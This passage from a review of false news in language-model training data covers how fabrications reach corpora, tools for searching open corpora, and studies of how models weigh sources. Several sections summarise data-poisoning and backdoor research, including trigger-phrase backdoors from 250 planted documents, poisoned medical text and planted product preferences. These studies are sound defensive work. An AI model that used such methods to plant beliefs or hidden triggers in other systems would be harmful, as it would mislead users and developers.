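A direct search of a corpus can confirm the step that DFRLab had to infer. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports such a search for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Two Common Crawl crawls from 2025 contained 36 of these pages. The researchers searched the 443 million documents that FineWeb had kept from the same crawls and found one of the 36, with a timestamp that matched Common Crawl's to the second. FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with 98.5 percent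 confidence. This is only one page, but it proves that its text went from the website to the archive and then into a released corpus.

### An error that nobody planted

Nonsense can take the same route by accident. In early 2025 scientists noticed the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in published papers. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces it to two unrelated mistakes.

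In the 1950s, the journal Bacteriological Reviews printed two papers in columns. When someone digitised them decades later, the software read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next, producing the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". The phrase later appeared in two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019, probably through a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. The publisher Elsevier at first defended its use in one paper and later issued a correction.

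Snoswell and colleagues gave several language models snippets of the original papers to find out when models had picked up the nonsense phrase. GPT-3 consistently continued the snippets with the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still reproduced the error. From what is publicly known about each model's training data, the researchers concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

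They inferred this without searching the archive. GPT-3 is also far larger than GPT-2, so it might have memorized a rare phrase that a smaller model would not have, whatever the source. The origin of the phrase is much clearer than how it got into the models.

The case is useful because almost nobody would write the phrase independently, so a model that produces it has probably learned it from a text affected by one of the two mistakes, or from a later copy. Most false news contains no such distinctive phrase. The words "inspectors found cracks in the bridge" appear in many true reports, and a model could produce them about Port Ellery without having been trained on the consultant's story.

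### Tools for searching open corpora

Several public tools let researchers search for a known text in an open corpus. Many build on infini-gram, a search engine that uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary, and the number of matching entries is the number of times the phrase occurs.

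*Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a more compact index and has a public web page for searching the Pile, DCLM-Baseline and three Common Crawl archives from early 2025. A search returns a count and the matching documents within seconds. *OLMoTrace* (2025) takes an answer from one of the Allen Institute's open OLMo models, highlights long passages that also appear word for word in that model's training data, and shows the documents that contain them. A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but not that the model took it from the document shown.

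Neither tool will find a reworded story. To address this, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026), in *InfiniSearch*, have a language model suggest synonyms and related terms, which the system looks up in an infini-gram index. A search for the Port Ellery story could then include "fissures" and "structural damage" as well as "cracks". They used the system to explore a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens.

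The method is better at finding examples than at counting them. On a standard test collection, searches with a question's own key terms could reach 69.6 percent of the relevant documents, and the added terms raised this to 85 percent. But such broad searches return millions of documents. After Ruckdeschel and colleagues narrowed the results to a thousand per question, the list contained only 39 percent of the relevant documents. A researcher who counted the rewrites of a false story this way could miss more than half of them.

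In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) indexed 1.5 terabytes of web text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German that a Swiss project had prepared for training a language model. Their system can search for exact phrases or allow for spelling variations, and every search took less than two seconds. They tried it with lists of keywords associated with misinformation. A keyword search can't distinguish a false claim from an article that debunks it, so the system also shows the text around each hit for a person to read.

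### What a count of fabricated stories would need

Waight and colleagues counted text that overlaps with what a government wrote or approved, whether or not it was true, so their 1.64 percent doesn't estimate how much false news a corpus contains. It also doesn't cover fabrications in reputable outlets, such as the articles of Claas Relotius and Victoria Goldiee, which no government scripted. None of the studies above measured how many such fabrications a corpus contains.

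The matching method could be adapted to search for laundered news. A researcher would replace the scripted articles with ones that news outlets have withdrawn as fabrications, such as the essays that Business Insider removed. Invented quotations would make especially good search terms. Shane Fitzgerald made up Maurice Jarre's remark about "one long soundtrack" and added it to Wikipedia, so any page that contains the full quotation must derive from his edit. Some of those pages would be obituaries that present the quotation as real and others would be articles about the hoax, so somebody would have to read them to tell the two apart.

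Suppose the researcher starts with a list of 200 withdrawn articles and finds 60 of them in a corpus of ten million news articles. That would mean 30 percent of the known fabrications got in, but the corpus could contain more than 60 fabricated articles, because the list leaves out any that nobody has discovered.

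## What does a model learn from false news in its training data?

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text whether or not it is true, so the effect of a false story depends largely on how often the corpus repeats it and how much of the other text on the subject contradicts it.

### Forty documents against ten

Suppose the Port Ellery bridge is sound, and a corpus contains 50 documents with the words "the new bridge at Port Ellery is". In forty of them the next word is "cracked", and in ten it is "sound". Nothing else distinguishes the two groups. The average penalty for the model's predictions is the cross-entropy,

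H(q, p) = −Σ q(x) log p(x)

where q(x) is the share of documents that continue with the word x, and p(x) is the probability the model gives to that word. If the model divides all its probability between the two words and gives "cracked" a probability of p, this becomes

loss = −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.8, where its slope, −0.8/p + 0.2/(1 − p), is zero. The loss there is about 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each word an even chance and 1.33 for one that gives the true word a probability of 80 percent.

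A chatbot that picks words at random according to their probabilities would then produce "cracked" four times out of five. One that always picks the most probable word would produce it every time.

Copies count as separate evidence because the training loss is a sum over documents, and each document adds its own term even if it copies another. A reader who knew that all forty articles rested on the consultant's website would learn nothing from the last 39, but those 39 would still raise the model's probability for the false word from 1/11, or 9 percent, to 80 percent. Deduplication partly corrects this. If it reduced the forty articles to three reworded versions, the probability would fall to 3/13, or 23 percent.

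Real documents differ in much more than one word. A model also has knowledge from other text, and developers train it further after pretraining. Experiments give some idea of how much these factors change the simple calculation.

### False reports that agree with one another

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours the truth when true and false text are equally common. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched these frequencies would give the two solutions equal probability.

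When the errors in the training data were random, a model with 86 million weights favored the correct solution 59.0 percent of the time. When one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the figure was 48.8 percent, so the model had no preference for the truth. Models with up to 3 billion weights showed the same contrast. When the consistent errors outnumbered the correct solutions by four to one, the model gave the wrong solution the higher probability in 90 percent of pairs.

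Wrong answers that differ from each other also split their share of the probability. Suppose ten documents give the correct number of people charged with a crime and forty give wrong numbers, five for each of eight different figures. The correct number gets 20 percent of the probability and each wrong one gets 10 percent, so the correct number is still the most probable answer even though four-fifths of the documents are wrong. News laundering removes this protection because forty outlets that rewrite one article will usually repeat its error, while journalists who make mistakes independently rarely make the same one.

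Most of Krestnikov's evidence is mathematical, and in one variant the models slightly favored the truth over a consistent false rule. He also tried mixing Wikipedia paragraphs with versions in which he had swapped names consistently, for example by turning every "France" into "Japan". The models did not favor the originals there either.

### Clues in the surrounding text

A model can sometimes use the rest of a document to estimate whether a statement in it is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses news articles in which annotators labelled every event. About 2.1 percent of the events with a definite label were marked false, and pairs of these events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore lower its loss by tracking whether the statements in a document tend to be true.

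This is only indirect evidence about fabricated news, because such labels record how an article presents an event. An accurate article that denies two rumours would count as well. A fabricated article in a respected newspaper may contain few such clues, and the newspaper's name may wrongly suggest that the article is true.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switched back and forth between following truth and following plausibility as pretraining went on, rather than steadily getting better at telling them apart. The paper's test first shows a model obviously true or false claims, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then presents common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that judges claims by how plausible they sound will do badly on these. This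 matters for fabricated news because convincing fabrications are plausible almost by definition.

### The bushfire posts

In January 2020, during a severe bushfire season in Australia, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police reported on 6 January that they had taken legal action against 183 people since 8 November, but that figure included less serious offences, and some people only received a caution. They had charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

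Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, used these posts to continue pretraining Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained other copies with corrected versions of the posts, or neutral text, in the same positions. Each run used 256,000 tokens of training text, and the 100 misleading passages made up 1.76 percent of it. The researchers ran each condition three times and asked every resulting model 12 questions about the fires, ten of which did not mention arson.

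In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the misleading posts asserted that police had arrested people for arson. The figure was 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The misleading posts most affected requests for a short public briefing, where the claim appeared in 7 of 9 answers. The three runs on misleading posts ranged from 2 to 8 such answers out of 12, but no run in the other two conditions produced more than one.

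Only seven of the 15 false answers contained the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests. A developer who checked only for 183 would have missed more than half of the answers that repeated the false story.

To find out which part of the posts the model learned the claim from, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. They collected 12 answers for each combination.

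| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 7 | 0 |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 | 5 |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 8 | 5 |

Models learned the story from the wording even when the number was correct, and the wording also displaced the accurate version. Models trained on the "charged" wording described people as charged in at least half of their answers, while those trained on the "arrested" wording never did.

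The story probably lasted longer than the number because the number is arbitrary. A model has to retain 183 exactly, but "arrested for arson" is an ordinary phrase in reports about fires, and almost any number fits in front of it. Tian and Rizoiu compare this to human memory, which tends to keep the gist of a message longer than its details.

In a related test, the researchers asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberate fires, and checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100. The true answer, 24, is below both. About a quarter of the way through training on the misleading posts, 22 of 48 replies gave 183. By the end only three did, but most of the others had changed to 133, which is still far too high. The number of wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, even though the false figure of 183 had almost disappeared.

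The models did poorly on this question in every condition. After neutral training, 68 of 96 results were wrong, compared with 48 of 96 after training on the corrected posts, and no model gave 24 at the end. Models trained on the corrected posts often wrote that police had charged 14 people when they answered the 12 earlier questions. A small model trained on accurate articles can therefore also learn the right story with the wrong number. When Tian and Rizoiu put the correct legal categories into the question, the arrest claim disappeared from all 12 answers they tested.

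The experiment tested one claim on one small model, at a very high dose. The same 1.76 percent of the 5.9 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3 would be more than 100 billion tokens, more than any single news story could fill.

### Decisions that rest on a false fact

A false fact can also affect how a model performs tasks that don't test that fact directly. Tian and Rizoiu measured this with a guessing game about capital cities. They first trained eight open-weight models on short statements, including a thousand false ones for each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Control models received true statements in the same positions.

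In the game, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then chooses the capital from eight cards by picking the one that best fits the answers. A single wrong answer doesn't change the choice.

The models trained on false information only partly applied what they had learned from one kind of sentence to another kind of question. On direct tests, they preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of cases. In the game, their answers led to the false capital in only 2.7 to 21.3 percent of rounds, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than the control models' answers did.

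Game accuracy still fell in all eight models after the false training, by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points. Google's Gemma-2-9B had the largest drop, from 88.1 to 61.7 percent, and only 10.3 points of it came from the model choosing the false capital more often. The rule can also end up picking a third city, such as Madrid, if some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin.

A correct direct answer didn't guarantee correct decisions either. With 500 false statements per capital instead of a thousand, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet these cases accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which the smallest model's choice switched from the true capital to the false one. The false training had reduced the true capital's large lead in that model's preferences to a very small one.

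For these two models, the results fit the frequency calculation well. Their training text also contained 465 true statements about each capital. Adding 500 false ones made 52 percent of the statements false, and the models preferred the false capital in 54.5 percent of cases. Adding 1,000 made 68 percent false, and the models preferred the false capital every time, as a model would if it always chose the more common answer.

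Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair the models. Further training on text that left out the false statements did not help, and in one experiment false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements worked much better for direct questions. In the main repair experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B again preferred the true capital in at least 96.4 percent of comparisons.

But the repaired model got 10.8 percent of game rounds right, slightly worse than guessing. A control model that had the same extra training, but hadn't first been trained on false data, got 88.4 percent.

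The combination of false training and correction seems to have damaged the model's ability to use the fact at all, rather than leaving the false belief intact. The repaired model's answers led to the false capital in only 25 of 825 rounds, and its yes-or-no answers had become almost random. Before the repair, it had still got more than 80 percent of rounds right.

This happened in three runs of one small model, after false statements replaced every true one about the chosen capitals. When the researchers instead kept the true statements and added false ones, which is closer to conditions on the web, the repair reduced game accuracy only from 88.8 to 82.7 percent.

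### Overwriting something the model already knows

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) varied the share of false documents more systematically. The researchers chose 52 well-established facts and gave each a plausible false alternative, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. They presented both versions in several styles, including news reports, encyclopedia entries and forum posts. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models on these texts alone. The models had 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

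When 10 percent of the documents were false, the models gave the false answer to 5 to 9 percent of questions. At 50 percent, they gave it to 27 to 33 percent. At 90 or 100 percent, the rate was above 55 percent, with a peak of about 64 in the largest model. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50 to 100, but the detailed results show that rate only at the top.)

Generally, a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. If this share was about 30 percent at every dose, the false version made up roughly 7 to 13 percent of the remaining answers at the lowest dose, 39 to 47 percent at the middle one and 79 to 91 percent at the highest. These figures are close to the false documents' share of the new text. The models had presumably learned most of the facts during their original pretraining, but this did little to prevent false answers.

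Familiar facts were more vulnerable than specialised ones. A model's preferences tended to stay the same for long periods and then change suddenly. When Churina and colleagues asked in Russian, correct answers also became rarer, but more of the replies were unclear instead of false. Scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply, but those on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, mostly did not, so a developer who relied on TruthfulQA could have missed the problem.

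The researchers partly reversed the changes without retraining, by taking the internal signals that an unaltered copy of the model produced for a question and inserting them into the altered model at a chosen layer. At best, this restored the preference for the true answer in 56.8 percent of the cases where it had flipped. The method worked best near the final layers, where the inserted signals already largely determine the answer. It also requires an unaltered copy of the model, so it is more useful for finding where a change took place than for repairing a chatbot.

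The concentration of false text was again extreme, because the new text contained only these facts and their false versions. A developer updating a model with a month of web pages would mix a false story with a lot of unrelated text.

### How little false text can have an effect

Alber, Yang and colleagues used a much smaller share of false text in their Nature Medicine paper, which AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, summarises in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They simulated an attack on the Pile, an open training corpus, by adding false medical text written by AI. According to TechSpot, they targeted three medical fields, including neurosurgery. Clinicians judged whether passages were harmful without knowing which model had produced them.

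Replacing or corrupting as little as 0.001 percent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where team member Eric Oermann works. The most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not detect the problem.

False text's share of the entire corpus is a poor guide to its influence. Suppose 0.001 percent of a 100-billion-token corpus, or a million tokens, is false text about one treatment. If the corpus contained another four million tokens about that treatment, all accurate, a fifth of the text on it would be false. A benchmark covering all of medicine might include hardly any questions about that treatment and so miss the effect.

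The team also built a system that checks a model's answers against a database of known medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. Such a database would be harder to build for news, because a fabricated report often concerns an event that no reference work covers yet.

Instruction training may not remove these effects. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were planted text. In one experiment, the planted text favoured one product over another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as saying that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The models still leaned towards the planted answers after the researchers had trained them to be helpful and safe. Larger models were not clearly more or less affected.

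This was a lot of planted text, around a million tokens for each of the 100 comparisons, and it was formatted as conversations with a chatbot. The scripted Chinese news that Waight and colleagues gave to Llama 2 also continued to shift its answers after instruction training, so developers can't count on such training to erase a false story.

### Trigger phrases and contested facts

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 planted documents could change the behaviour of every model they tested. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

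The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and ordinary text otherwise. The 250 documents were equally effective in the smallest and largest models, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest models' training tokens and only 0.00016 percent of the largest models'.

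The trigger phrase appears only in the 250 planted documents, so gibberish follows it 100 percent of the time, however much clean text is added. Because the result depends on a phrase found nowhere else, it doesn't show that 250 fake articles could make any model believe any story.

Adding clean text can dilute a false claim, though not the trigger, because other documents also report the contested fact. If 250 articles give the false version and 10,000 give the true one, the false share is 250/10,250, or about 2.4 percent. With 20 times as many true articles, it would be about 0.12 percent.

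Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents, or whether the effect survives instruction training. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. The false capitals in Tian and Rizoiu's study were harder to remove with similar training, so the order in which a model sees true and false text may matter more in some cases than in others.

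An invented event in an obscure place falls between a trigger phrase and a contested fact. Hardly any other document mentions the Port Ellery bridge, so a few false articles could make up nearly all the text about it. But a few articles may be too few for a model to learn from, although larger models generally need fewer examples. A fabricated quotation from a prime minister and the prime minister's denial would probably both appear in many more articles.

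## Can a model learn which sources to trust?

The calculation for the Port Ellery bridge gave every document the same weight, so forty false articles outweighed ten true ones. A model that learned which sources are usually right could do better. Pretraining might produce such a model without anyone planning it, because knowing which sources are reliable makes other text easier to predict.

Suppose an encyclopedia and a gossip forum disagree about the year a bridge opened. Most other documents that mention the year, such as council minutes and school essays, will probably agree with the encyclopedia. A model that takes the year from the encyclopedia will therefore predict those documents better than one that takes it from the forum. The same happens with many other facts, so training should gradually favour weights that rely more on text resembling the encyclopedia's.

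A model that weighed sources perfectly would follow Bayes' rule. If a source answers a share *r* of yes-or-no questions correctly, its answer multiplies the odds in that answer's favour by r/(1 − r). This multiplier is 19 for a source that is right 95 percent of the time and 1.5 for one that is right 60 percent of the time. If the two disagree and there is no other evidence, the odds favour the better source by 19 to 1.5, which is a probability of about 93 percent. Counting one document from each source would put the probability at 50 percent.

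### Experiments with invented sources

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could learn which of two news sources to believe. They fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they trained it further, on a small, specialised dataset describing 60 invented chatbots. For each chatbot, a source called TechNews gave one account of what it does, and a source called BusinessNews gave another.

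For 40 of the chatbots, the dataset also contained unsourced descriptions, each matching one of the two accounts. TechNews's reliability was the share of these descriptions that matched its account. For the other 20 chatbots, the dataset contained only the two conflicting accounts, and the researchers asked the model what each of these chatbots does.

| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
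|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Both sources described each of the 20 test chatbots, so the model couldn't have found the better answer by counting reports about that chatbot. At 75 percent reliability, it nearly always chose the source that was more often right, rather than dividing its answers three to one.

But this was an easy version of the problem. There were only two sources, every account had a label, and the sources always disagreed. The model only had to recall a description. In a harder version, it had to behave like the chatbot that the better source described, and the early results were inconclusive.

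Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked whether a source's past record changes how much a model learns from its later statements (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, 2024). They mainly used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and facts about 4,000 famous people. In the main experiment, each person got a meaningless alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. A definition linked the alias to the name and began with one of two tags, random six-character strings that stood for two sources.

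In the first stage of training, the model received definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. The answers agreed with every definition that carried the first tag and contradicted every definition that carried the second. If a definition with the first tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, for example, the answers described xyz as a queen.

In the second stage, the model received definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions. When the researchers then asked about these aliases, the model gave more correct answers about those with the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage had shown which tag to believe. The tags were random, so the difference must have come from the first stage.

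The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. The effect was small but persisted across 20 runs with different random strings. It first became noticeable in models with a billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. It may occur because the first stage aligned two kinds of weight change, so that learning a reliable definition also pushed the model towards the right answers to related questions. Measurements of those changes fit this explanation, but the researchers don't consider it settled.

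One result is hard to explain if the model simply learned to trust the reliable source. On a test that asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions that had a third tag it had never encountered than with those that had the reliable tag. It may have learned to discount the bad source more than to trust the good one.

### A test with realistic documents

Real documents don't carry tags that are always right or always wrong. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used more natural text and found little sign that credibility matters. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to adopt false claims, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they mixed 40,000 AI-written supporting documents, including imitation news articles and academic papers, with the same number of ordinary web pages.

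They then had an AI system revise the documents. One version attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another attributed them to invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations. The model adopted the false claims to the same extent with all three versions. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but this revision also made many documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

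This is probably the best evidence against the idea that models learn more from credible-looking text, but the design could have hidden an effect. All the documents supported the same claim, so credible sources never conflicted with doubtful ones. In a separate test, learning false claims typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents. This experiment used 40,000, which may have taught the claim so thoroughly that credibility could add little.

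### What training left behind

Another approach is to test finished models. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023), an early test from Google, examined whether a model's answers agree with professional fact-checkers. The researchers collected 14,225 claims that fact-checkers had clearly judged true or false, about 88 percent of them false. They gave the model the date and country of each fact-check and asked whether the claim was true.

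A model that always answered "no" would be right 88 percent of the time, so the team used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on true and false claims. Guessing gives 0.5. The smallest version of Google's PaLM-2 scored 0.51 because it rejected nearly everything, including 95 percent of the true claims. The middle version scored 0.72 and the largest 0.80.

The prompt contained no article, so these scores mainly reflect what the models had learned in training. They don't show that the larger models had learned to trust fact-checkers. A larger model might have memorised more of the fact-checks, or the correct version of a claim might have been more common in its training data. When a model gave a wrong answer, the test couldn't show whether it had misjudged a source or never learned the relevant fact.

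### Judging a source and using the judgement

Most later tests put the source in the prompt, which makes it easier to see what goes wrong. A model can misjudge a source, or judge it correctly and then fail to use that judgement.

For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. Each document imitated a particular website, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to the anonymous forum 4chan, and had a matching web address. In the prompts, they told the models being tested to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table gives the error rates for imitations of 4chan and The New York Times.

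| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only a 4chan post has the answer | 90.5% | 99.5% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| Follow the newspaper when the two contradict each other | 24.2% | 13.0% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| Keep the forum's facts out of a summary based on both | 49.7% | 31.2% | 4.7% | 54.3% |

When the newspaper and the forum directly contradicted each other, OpenAI's o3 followed the newspaper 97 percent of the time, so it could evidently tell the two sources apart. But when only the forum gave an answer, o3 almost always repeated it. This would be a serious weakness in a data void, where a search may find only an unreliable page.

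All the models could identify the better sources when asked separately. In one test, a Reuters article and an article from an unreliable site gave different colours for Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini wrote that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, but still answered that it didn't know the colour. In another test, Gemini's reasoning included a warning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary included a grant programme from the fan fiction.

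The shirt question came from a set of 413 pairs of real news articles into which the researchers had inserted small contradictions. GPT-4o made errors on 28.8 percent of these pairs, compared with an average of 20.3 percent for the invented documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest the real articles were harder to tell apart because both looked like news. Sites that launder stories may pose the same difficulty, since they also imitate news.

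Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measured the two kinds of failure separately. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Haiti in 1984. They then told each model that a named news site had given a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 news sites were real and had reliability scores based on several expert ratings, but the researchers had made up the attributions.

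A model that weighs sources well should change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models hardly did so. In comparisons of two sites making the same claim, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable one only 51 or 52 percent of the time. The size of the change correlated at 0.07 with a site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. Larger and newer models were better at recognising good claims, but no better at distinguishing good sources.

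To find out why, the team asked the models to rate each site before answering again. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts' scores, so the models partly misjudged the sites. The size of their changes had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so they also only partly used those ratings. Asking for ratings helped, raising the correlation between the changes and the experts' scores to 0.089.

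These correlations would be below 1 even for a sensible model. A model that already has the right answer should keep it whichever newspaper contradicts it, and a figure three times too high should look doubtful whoever publishes it. The models kept their original answer in nearly half of the trials. But these reasons don't easily explain why the result was so close to chance in all 13 models.

Models sometimes fail to use a judgement about a source's reliability even when the prompt supplies it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading which option a predictor had chosen and how often the predictor was right. Both models moved towards the predictor's choice even when it was right 25 percent of the time or never. With four options, 25 percent is no better than guessing, so the choice should have had no effect, and a choice by a predictor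 that is never right should have counted against that option.

Models take some account of information about a source's reliability. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swapped "high" and "low" reliability labels on evidence without changing the text. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the models' confidence and their searches for more evidence changed as they should.

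### Adding source labels to pretraining

Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that models are poor at this partly because developers usually train them on text without information about its source. A model then has to recognise sources mainly from their style. Developers could add source information by putting each document's web address before its text.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 8 billion weights. For the first 90 percent of training, each document began with its domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, which the models saw but didn't have to predict. The last 10 percent used ordinary text without domains, so that the finished models would also work without them.

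A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 percent on ten standard tests. A normally trained model got 55.7 percent with 160 billion tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7 percent. Users also had some control over the finished model through the address they put at the start of a prompt. On one test of common sense, the model scored 60.9 percent when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website and 53.6 percent when it began with 4chan's. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's text less toxic.

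None of this shows that the model gave more weight to true claims or to reliable newspapers. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a meaningless string, the average score was still 56.7 percent, so the benefit didn't depend on recognising a name such as Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that the model may learn which groups of documents are useful, or that grouping may help it organise what it learns without any judgement of quality.

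The result with meaningless strings fits both explanations. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used random strings, and their model still learned which ones to rely on. To decide between the explanations, somebody would have to train a model on conflicting claims from labelled sites and check which claims it adopts.

Two other studies disagree about which labels speed up training, though neither result concerns factual reliability. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained normally on 100 billion, while scores for educational quality made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores can speed up training too, if they are fine-grained.

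### A fabrication under a trusted name

A model that weighed sources well would be less likely to learn false stories from unreliable sites. But it might be more likely to learn a fabrication from a reputable outlet, because the fabricated article has the cues the model has learned to rely on.

Suppose a model gives the cracks in the Port Ellery bridge a 5 percent chance of being real and treats the consultant's trade website as right 60 percent of the time. If the website reports the cracks, the odds rise from 1:19 to 1.5:19, or about 7 percent. If the claim appears instead in a newspaper that the model treats as right 95 percent of the time, the odds rise to 19:19, or 50 percent. The newspaper makes the claim much more credible even though nobody has inspected the bridge.

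This is an inference for real training corpora. Nobody seems to have compared models trained on a fabricated story credited to a trusted outlet with models trained on the same story credited to an obscure one, when other reports in the data contradict it.

In one version of their experiment with artificial data, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made definitions with the good tag true 95 percent of the time and those with the bad tag false 95 percent of the time. The model learned the good tag's *false* definitions better than the bad tag's *true* ones. A source's general record outweighed the evidence about the particular claim, which is the weakness that news laundering exploits.

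Several tests have found that models are also influenced more by authoritative sources when the text is in the prompt. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave misleading documents to AI agents that search for information and write reports. On average, the agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0 percent of cases when it came from a high-authority source and 46.2 percent when it came from a low-authority one. The document's format made a larger difference. The agents adopted the false conclusion 61.0 percent of the time when it was presented as a research paper, 44.0 percent as a news article and 37.5 percent as a social media post.

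Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed models screenshots of news articles and changed only the name at the top. They asked the models whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave "yes" a probability of about 99.8 percent with The New York Times's name and 1 percent with the National Enquirer's. Its ranking of eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings, although it rated the Daily Mail too highly. The model had therefore learned the outlets' reputations fairly accurately in training.

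The researchers also wrote well-sourced and suspicious versions of the same facts. When the suspicious version appeared under a trusted outlet's name, the model still tended to judge it credible, and the name had about 1.8 times as much influence as the content. But the researchers asked the model about the source, so an answer based largely on the outlet's name isn't clearly a mistake. Asking whether the reported event had happened would have been a better test of laundering.

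Attributing a false claim to reputable outlets doesn't always make it more convincing. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by three identical reports. They attributed the reports either to invented outlets or to Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC.

| Model | Lies accepted, invented outlets | Lies accepted, reputable outlets |
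|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 71% | 69% |
| phi4 | 90% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 50% |

The famous names didn't make any of the models more likely to accept the lies. With three differently worded reports, the names made almost no difference, though three of the models already accepted nearly every lie. Metales and colleagues used claims about people the models could know nothing about, so these results may not carry over to public figures. But they suggest that models can accept a fabrication without a famous outlet's name if several reports appear to agree.

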